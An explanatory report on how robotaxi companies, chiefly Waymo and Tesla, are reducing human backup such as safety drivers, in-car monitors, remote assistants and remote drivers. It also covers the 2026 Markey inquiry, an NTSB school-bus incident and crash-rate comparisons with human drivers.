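# Industry plans to phase out human fallback in robotaxis, delivery robots and humanoid robots

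## Kinds of human backup and the stages of removing them

Companies market robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots and humanoid home robots as autonomous, but most of these machines still rely on human backup (also called human fallback), meaning people who step in when the machine's own control fails or stalls. Some ride in the vehicle, some work at a screen in another city or country, and some go out to collect a machine that has stopped. Robotaxi companies have already removed part of this workforce, and makers of delivery robots and humanoids say they will do the same.

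A storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 showed what human backup is for. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars there with no employee inside. One of them blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another sat disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of machine incidents. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. Who could have helped the car at Oak and Cole depends on how many people Waymo still keeps to help stranded cars.

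### Who can help a stuck robot

In the earliest stage of road testing, the car carries a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road throughout and can take the wheel at once. Each safety driver covers one car. A safety driver would probably have seen the water on Oak Street and turned off before reaching it. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April, likewise defines a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and can take over immediately.

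An in-car monitor is an employee who rides along, often in the passenger seat, and can stop the car or call for help but does not sit at the controls. Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service with in-car monitors. A monitor has to react as fast as a safety driver and also covers only one car, so replacing drivers with monitors saves no wages. The company can, however, show that the car drives with nobody aboard in a position to steer. A monitor could have stopped a car that was heading into deep water, but could have done little for one that had already stopped in it.

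A remote driver controls the vehicle from elsewhere. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary known as J3016, defines remote driving as steering, braking, accelerating or shifting gear from a distance in real time. Companies often call this teleoperation. A remote driver can handle only one moving vehicle at a time and must react about as fast as someone behind the wheel, despite the delay of the data link. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report of an inquiry into seven US companies, draws on research finding that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Low speed reduces the danger, and Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), also counts as a remote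 driver someone who only watches from afar, ready to intervene immediately for safety.

With remote assistance, the distant worker answers a question and the vehicle's software does the driving. SAE gives two examples. In one, a car meets unannounced road works, and the assistant supplies a new path for it to follow. In the other, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Waiting several seconds for an answer delays the passenger, but the car can wait safely, so one person can cover many vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that early in 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars. If every car was on the road and every assistant worked without a pause, the average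 car could have had at most 84 seconds of human attention per hour. That is too little for continuous remote steering but enough for four twenty-second questions an hour, and the ratio alone cannot show how often the cars needed help.

An assistant might have offered the car on Oak Street another route if it could still move. When a vehicle cannot move, somebody has to go to it. A roadside crew can do everything, including driving the car away by hand or towing it, but it takes minutes or hours to arrive and handles one vehicle at a time while covering a whole district. Until the crew arrives, people nearby have to deal with the problem. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman waits behind two motionless Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes and finally calls the police.

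California's rules set part of the order in which human backup is removed. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to deploy, and that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. Operators who leave the vehicle sometimes move to remote roles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that it had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistance specialists.

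### What a Level 4 system has to do alone

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels by who does which part of the driving. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while a driver watches the road and corrects the software. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. When something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, the software must bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. At Level 5, the system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

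A Level 4 vehicle may still receive remote advice, but it must be able to reach safety if nobody answers. Aurora requires its truck to make a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as pulling off the freeway, so the advice decides only whether the trip continues. A vehicle that needs a remote person to get it out of trouble is Level 3, even with nobody on board. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass an obstacle. The vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person drives it past, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the pass itself. A Level 4 vehicle can still be driven remotely after a safe stop. In one J3016 example, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down, parks itself at the side of a campus road, and then returns to its yard under a remote driver.

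Whether the car at Oak and Cole reached a minimal risk condition depends on how the term is defined. J3016 accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path in some circumstances. It also lists flooded roads among the conditions that might force even a Level 5 system to give up a trip, and suggests pulling over and waiting. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that can brake reaches it, and Level 3 ceases to exist. It proposed distinguishing the state a system can attain from the state one should expect of it, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. Under this distinction, a stop in the lane is excusable if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, but not if the car loses its sensors in a collision with a deer, because the car could still have rolled to the shoulder and only its driving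 system prevented it.

By that measure, the car's stop on Oak Street was a system failure only if human drivers could have steered around the flood. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reprinted an account from the local site SFist that described two flooded lanes on Oak Street and water up to three feet deep in parts of the city. Those details don't establish whether drivers could have avoided the flood.

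Calling a vehicle Level 4 also doesn't prove that it can perform at that level. SAE states that manufacturers assign levels to express what they designed a system to do, and that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment.

The line between advising and driving is in dispute too. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks one could fairly say that the car drops to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds the exchange lasts. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant supplied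 wrong information. The safeguard is probably weakest where the help matters most, because software that asks for help when it cannot interpret a scene has little to check the answer against.

Remote assistance also does not help a vehicle that never requests it. Koopman told AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent requests are a cost problem, and that the safety risk is a car "driving confused without realizing it". The faults that led Waymo to recall all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 may be examples. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

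### Why "driverless" does not mean "without people"

Companies usually call a vehicle driverless when no employee is aboard, whether or not it has remote staff. SAE's term "driverless operation" is broader and also covers a car with staff inside, as long as none of them is driving or standing by to drive. "Unsupervised" usually means that nobody in the driver's seat has to watch the road. J3016 uses "supervise" only for the driver of a Level 1 or Level 2 system, so a car can be unsupervised in that sense while someone in an office watches its cameras.

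SAE avoids the term "autonomous" because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside parties. The vehicles now on the road do depend on it. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) use remote staff, and none would disclose how often those staff intervene. May Mobility said its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that figures from different companies are not comparable. The point about comparison is fair, but it does not explain why a company could not publish its own trend. Other workers play no part in the driving. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) interviews one of them, a depot worker, about the labour behind Waymo's cars. These workers are not backup in the strict sense, but the service could not run without them.

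### Two views of the people who remain

On one view, human backup is temporary. When a person takes the wheel or answers a question, this creates a record of a situation the software could not handle and of what a competent human did about it. Engineers use the record to improve the software, that kind of situation stops producing requests for help, and each worker covers more machines until the job is no longer worth filling. Aurora records its remote sessions and reviews them partly for this purpose. Supporters can also point to staffing ratios. A commentary on Human Progress (2026), a website devoted to evidence of progress, cited Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000 cars as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving on its own. It contrasted this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars before loosening the rule. Some makers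 of home humanoids, including 1X with its NEO robot, also describe remote operation by their staff as a temporary stage.

The opposing view is that some human role will and should remain. The practical argument is that a growing fleet keeps encountering new situations. As Waymo spread to 15 US cities, its cars kept running into problems they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The legal argument is that a police officer at a blocked intersection needs someone who can answer, and Koopman notes that a car is not a legal person and so cannot be responsible for its own driving. The moral argument is that a decision to put a bystander at risk should belong to somebody who can answer for it, even if the machines drive better than people. Koopman expects remote assistants to stay, and would therefore judge whether the vehicle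 and assistant together are safe enough.

Much of the practical disagreement is about how fast the software improves relative to how fast the fleet grows. If requests for help per mile halve every year while the fleet's mileage doubles, the company needs as many assistants as before, even though each car drives twice as far between requests. Companies can phase out human backup only if the software improves faster than the fleet grows, and they don't publish the figures that would show whether it does.

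The same questions apply to every case, whether the machine is a taxi, a delivery robot or a humanoid:

- What did the company remove? Moving an employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat takes away the power to steer and leaves a person in the car.
- What replaced it? The answer may be better software, or it may be people somewhere else, in which case it matters what they can do, how fast they must do it and how many machines each of them covers.
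- What evidence did the company give? This can range from an announcement to a safety case, which California's rules define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk.
- Can outsiders check it? California now demands more collision reports and mileage data and can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets out. For remote help there is less to go on: the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a federal bill with reporting requirements only after all seven companies had declined to give the numbers voluntarily.

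## Waymo: from drivers in the car to remote advisers

Waymo removed drivers from its cars one area at a time and kept remote staff to assist the cars. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and in late 2017 it started running some of its minivans around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. In an early application for a driverless permit, Waymo cited nearly a decade of work, 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. The driverless cars stayed in an area where cars with test drivers had already run extensively, and Waymo kept running a separate fleet with test drivers.

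By 2018, Waymo had procedures for emergencies in cars without a driver, which it set out in a guide for police. According to the guide, a car whose airbag deploys brakes to a stop and alerts remote specialists, and Waymo may send an employee to the scene. NZ Herald, reporting on the guide, put the Phoenix fleet at 600 vehicles and said they had been carrying members of the public without a backup driver for nearly a year.

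### City by city

Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. The service started very small. The mileage that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took from Waymo's own reports comes to 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix for the whole of 2020, which the fleet of early 2026 covered in about three hours. Later cities grew faster, as the yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues and the running totals that Waymo publishes show:

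| City | Opened to the public | Driverless miles in the opening year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Total through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

Austin, where a limited service began in 2024, and Atlanta bring the total to 271.3 million.

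Waymo usually lets its own employees ride in its driverless cars before it admits the public, so that it can debrief them on how the service handles pick-ups, stalls and confused passengers. In California, the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, grants separate permissions for a pilot and for full deployment, each with or without a driver. Waymo lists all four among its authorisations. Waymo told Markey that it still hires professional drivers to validate its technology in the cities it serves.

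Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them with $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 US metropolitan areas, is preparing to enter about a dozen more, and has plans for ten other countries (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa, three of the 15, opened to the public in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, so outsiders have to estimate it.

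*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's regulator showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. In February, Waymo had reported 400,000 a week for the whole country.

### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo has described its remote assistance in some detail twice, in the post *Fleet response* (2024), which includes example videos, and in its letter to Markey of 17 February 2026. A car might need this assistance when it approaches road works where the cones stand in an odd pattern and it is unclear which lane they close.

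When a Waymo car's software sends a request for help, the system passes it to a free remote assistant certified for that type of question. The assistants wait in a common pool, and none of them has been watching the car beforehand. Waymo says the software may send a request even when it could confidently continue without help.

The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras next to a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. Here the assistant only has to say which lane the cones close. Other requests are simpler, such as checking that the cabin is clean. For harder requests, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or can draw a path for it to consider. On one narrow, blocked street, an assistant guided a car to use a private driveway, which Waymo's software normally avoids, to make more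 room for a truck.

While a request for help from a remote assistant is pending, the software keeps driving or waits. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

If a remote assistant answers, the software determines whether to follow the suggestion. In one Waymo video, the car holds off on a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then reverses to make space once the road is clear. Waymo tests this ability to refuse unsafe paths with every software release. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the assistant then returns to the pool. If the car still can't move, a roadside crew fetches it. If the connection drops, the car looks for a place to pull over.

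### The people who answer

Roughly 70 assistants were on duty at any one time in February 2026, about half in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The Philippine staff must hold a local driving licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at upper-intermediate level. Waymo retrains all assistants every six months, and any who make a mistake immediately lose their certification until they are retrained. It scores them on the accuracy and speed of their answers.

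Emergencies such as collisions, police encounters and towing go to the Event Response Team, a group of senior assistants who all work in the United States. In one case recorded by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a car in Santa Monica braked from 17 miles per hour but still struck a child, who suffered minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

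Waymo's remote staff can't always resolve a problem from a distance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo manually at the scene of a shooting in Austin. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car, then almost another minute to disengage the software and drive to a nearby garage with Waymo's staff on the line. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes.

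Waymo can move a stopped car remotely. If a car halts in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained team member can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used this tool outside training. It is the closest thing to remote driving that Waymo has described, and using it regularly would make the company's statement that it has never used remote drivers harder to defend.

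The median one-way signal delay between a car and Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, compared with 250 milliseconds for the Philippines. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than distance, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same delay.

### Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. The next day Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants worked overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The senator's staff asked further questions and published their report on 31 March. The report relies on what the companies chose to tell the staff, who had no power to audit them and did not visit any operations centre.

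According to the report, all seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo is the only one that uses staff overseas and the only one with a substantial share of remote staff who lack a US driving licence. Delays differ widely between companies, so each has in effect chosen its own safety limit. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff doubted this because of a school bus incident in Austin.

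The findings on staff abroad are weaker. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that Waymo's delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from its US centres. But the same report lists a delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator for Motional, whose remote staff are all in the United States, so distance can't be the main cause. The extra tenth of a second also matters little to a remote adviser who needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer. It would matter a lot for remote driving, which is one reason Waymo gives for avoiding it. The office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

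Waymo's refusal to give numbers is more serious. The company told Markey that it tracks requests in detail, by city and time of day, to plan its staffing. It withheld the figures, saying they are trade secrets and that the raw number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them unaided. The second reason is fair for the raw number, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led a person to change the car's plan, and it doesn't apply to that question.

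In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) criticized people for taking satisfaction in treating Peña's answer as a shameful admission, and wanted the partnership between people and automated vehicles to become a normal topic of conversation. That seems right, but the numbers would improve the conversation.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes the Austin incident of 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signalling this way.

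An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

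So the software acted correctly until it took the assistant's advice. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. Markey's report raised the possibility that the assistant lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits well, because the assistant worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed the picture.

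The incident shows a limit to Waymo's statement that the software can reject advice. In the example with the cyclist, the car's own sensors could detect the danger in the suggested path. With the bus, the answer "No" created no obstacle for the sensors to detect. To reject it, the software would have needed a rule for this kind of doubt, such as asking a second assistant or staying put until the bus moved. Either would have caused little inconvenience, since the car was empty.

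The January incident, in which a person gave the wrong answer, came after Waymo had supposedly dealt with the problem by updating its software. Federal regulators had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for the update on 10 December. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that investigators are also examining a case from 25 March.

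Without the NTSB, outsiders would have struggled to learn of the assistant's part in the bus incident. Markey had asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo replied five weeks after the incident and declined, citing confidentiality. It pointed to the crash reports it files with the federal road safety regulator without redacting the narratives. But the bus incident was not a crash, so those reports would not cover it.

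### Is the adviser a driver?

Koopman watched the February hearing and disputed Waymo's wording. Waymo had said that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task, and Koopman replied that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. Waymo had also described the assistant's information as "just one additional input". Koopman compared this to an accelerator pedal, which for decades has been one input among many to a computer that decides how much power reaches the wheels, though the person pressing it is still considered to be driving. If assistants are drivers, regulators have to ask what licence they need, which jurisdiction they fall under and who is responsible for their mistakes.

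In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo answers its critics by pointing out that assistants only respond to requests and that the software can refuse their advice. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected a comparison between the assistants and aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish. The software also handles everything urgent, including braking and swerving to avoid a collision, without waiting for anyone.

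In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres, examining whether the work there counted as assistance or as remote driving. It found that the work conformed to the best practice for remote assistance. An industry consortium wrote that best practice, so the audit confirms that Waymo follows the industry's own distinction between the two.

Waymo has the better case on definitions, because the assistant's role in Novi was very close to SAE's empty-bag example of remote assistance. Koopman's argument is stronger on responsibility. On East Oltorf Street, one word from a person decided whether the car moved. Waymo has shown that its assistants don't need quick reflexes, but a driver also has to judge whether it is lawful to go, and at that moment the assistant made that judgment.

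### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's main evidence that its cars do not need drivers is their crash record. The newest peer-reviewed comparisons are its own. In July 2026 it announced that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted two studies, one on the time of driving and one on the place, in a post reprinted by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*. *Do time of day and day of week matter* covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. It combines 2023 police crash records from four counties with detailed traffic counts to calculate how often human drivers crash at each hour. Human crash rates on city streets were highest between midnight and 3:59 a.m. A comparison that ignores the hour will therefore understate the advantage of a robotaxi fleet that does much of its driving on weekend nights.

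*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, is still the main peer-reviewed source for results by type of crash. Kusano and colleagues built the human benchmark from state police records and mileage on the same kinds of road, weighted it towards the districts where Waymo drives most, and corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, while average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, including 97% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 96% fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions.

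An independent IIHS study found a smaller but still large safety advantage for Waymo. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and assessed whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They judged that only 22% met or might have met that test. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024.

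The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco had a 90% reduction in injury crashes, the largest of any city. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because the two studies count different crashes over different periods. IIHS's coding also relies on judgement, and its researchers consider the method too laborious to keep up as fleets grow.

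The published comparisons also leave out freeways, which Waymo's cars now use, and the cities in the data get little snow, unlike Denver. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for anyone to calculate its crash rate.

Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, people were hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. The IIHS result is less affected because it counts police-reportable crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

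The crash record has a more basic limit as evidence about human backup. Waymo's cars drove all these miles with remote assistants available, so the record measures the cars and the assistants together. It gives good grounds for taking the driver out of the seat, but it doesn't show what would happen without the assistants, and the federal crash data can't be used to separate the two. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "none" as the operator. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "remote", which covers both remote assistance and remote driving.

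Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record on school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The estimate is rough, and five people also drove past the bus on East Oltorf Street. Still, a fleet can be much safer than people on average but much worse at one particular thing.

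### Whether the assistants will go

Waymo has not promised to end remote assistance. In 2024 it wrote that its software needs less help as it improves, but that "a helpful human is no more than a touch of a button away". It went a little further in its letter to Markey, writing that requests per mile had fallen materially, that it expected this to continue, and that its staffing would "change accordingly". That could mean more staff or fewer, and Waymo also wrote in the letter that it will maintain a mix of local and international assistants as it expands around the world.

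Waymo's expansion plan makes cuts to its remote staff unlikely soon. For 70 people to cover 20,000 cars as they covered 3,000, requests per car would have to fall by 85% by the end of 2027. Koopman wrote in February that the industry seems to keep expecting to stop needing remote assistants "any month now", and that it had been just as wrong a year earlier. Waymo's public statements are instead consistent with expecting fewer requests per car while always keeping someone available to answer them.

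## Tesla in Austin: from passenger-seat monitors to empty cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and first carried passengers without one seven months later, on 22 January 2026. It had driven far fewer miles by then than Waymo had when it removed its drivers. Like Waymo, Tesla kept remote staff, but it lets them drive the cars.

### From June 2025 to December 2026

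The service began as a pilot for invited riders, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) puts the fleet at about a dozen cars. These were Model Y SUVs running a modified version of Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to private owners. Each car carried a human monitor, who at first sat in the front passenger seat. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, described the monitor as having "a finger on a kill switch".

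Tesla may also have put some monitors in the driver's seat, which would in effect make them safety drivers, able to steer as well as stop the car. O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in two Austin crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026. Tesla mentioned a monitor in its own accounts of those crashes but did not specify the seat, so the monitors' position is unconfirmed.

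Tesla was preparing to remove the monitors by December 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another Robotaxi crash*. The 22 January date comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in Motorhead (2026), an investor newsletter sharply critical of the company. The change was gradual. Two of Tesla's cars crashed in March, and both still had a monitor aboard, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

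In April, Tesla began robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, but only in small zones with a handful of cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours to complete a trip of about five miles. Around June, outside observers could find only about 20 cars running without monitors in all of Tesla's cities.

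On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. Two weeks later Tesla announced that its cars had driven over a million miles with no monitor aboard, up from 380,000 in late July. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) lists the cities as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla kept monitors in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California still requires them. It also dropped an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin, and by mid-November it was offering rides around the clock in all its cities, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

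Tesla's plans at the start of the year went further. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote that the company intended to launch in seven US cities in the first half of 2026 and expected to be in half of the states by the end of the year, CBS News reported. By early September Tesla was operating in Austin and five other cities, across three states. In January Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he expected the company eventually to make "far more Cybercabs than all of our other vehicles combined", but he gave no date.

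Tesla also gave the public little evidence that the cars were ready. It has not released detailed safety figures for its driverless service or said how often staff have to step in. It does publish safety reports on Full Self-Driving in customers' cars, but a driver must supervise those cars at all times, so the reports don't measure how the software performs alone.

### A car without a steering wheel

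On 3 September Tesla also began public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that this raised a legal question because federal safety standards generally require a car to have all of those parts. A company that wants to omit them normally asks the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, for an exemption, which covers only a small number of vehicles a year. Tesla has announced no exemption and appears to rely on self-certification, the usual US system in which a carmaker declares that its model meets the standards and the regulator checks afterwards.

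NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's declaration, including how far it depended on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. One could read a rule about how a brake pedal must work as irrelevant to a car without one, or as a requirement that the car have one. Stanciuc also notes a Department of Transportation proposal to let autonomous vehicles go without a brake pedal, which would settle part of the dispute in Tesla's favour. The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment, so even a clean result would not show how well the software drives.

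Removing the steering wheel also removes a form of human backup. A police officer can't get in and drive a Cybercab away, as one did with the Waymo at the Austin shooting. NHTSA says only that the car lacks "permanently attached" manual controls, so a roadside crew may be able to plug some in. Without them, a stuck Cybercab needs a tow truck or a remote driver. Motorhead includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to a remote operator through a Cybercab.

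By mid-November Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved test versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour that sent someone to hospital, while Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same filings, states that both injury crashes happened during faster test drives with a driver aboard. In both accounts, the driverless crashes happened at very low speeds.

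### Why outsiders count the cars

Tesla doesn't break down its driverless mileage by city, and because it is silent about its fleet, outsiders count the cars themselves. The best-known count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website. Around June it showed 34 active cars, 20 of them running without monitors, down from 25, according to a headline in Feedbagel's news roundup *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two low-speed crashes while under remote teleoperator control*. Another headline there said Tesla had registered 42 robotaxis in Texas. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* cited the tracker's count of roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

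Such counts can be too low or too high. The tracker may miss a car that works at night or in a quiet district. A car that has gone back to having a monitor may stay on the driverless list until someone rides in it again. Registrations overstate the number of cars in service because they include cars that never carry passengers.

The tracker's count of 20 cars was plausible for the spring because it roughly fits Tesla's reported mileage. At 100 miles a day each, 20 cars would have covered about 360,000 miles from 22 January to late July, close to the 380,000 that Tesla reported. But the count is far too low for the autumn if Motorhead's estimates are right. They put the fleet's total at a little over one million miles on 3 September and nearly two million by the end of the month. That is some 30,000 miles or more a day, which would take at least 200 cars driving 150 miles each.

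Official figures for the fleet are also imprecise. NHTSA estimated 1,000 vehicles when it opened the Cybercab audit in September. In October it gave the same estimate for Cybercabs and robotaxi Model Ys together, so the number is evidently a rough guess.

Outsiders also struggle to match a crash to a particular car, because NHTSA publishes only the first part of the vehicle identification number. For one crash in Houston, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395*, an entry on a website that tracks robotaxis, lists 30 possible cars.

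### Remote staff who drive

In a letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that it limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour, but it did not give the average or worst-case delay between car and operator.

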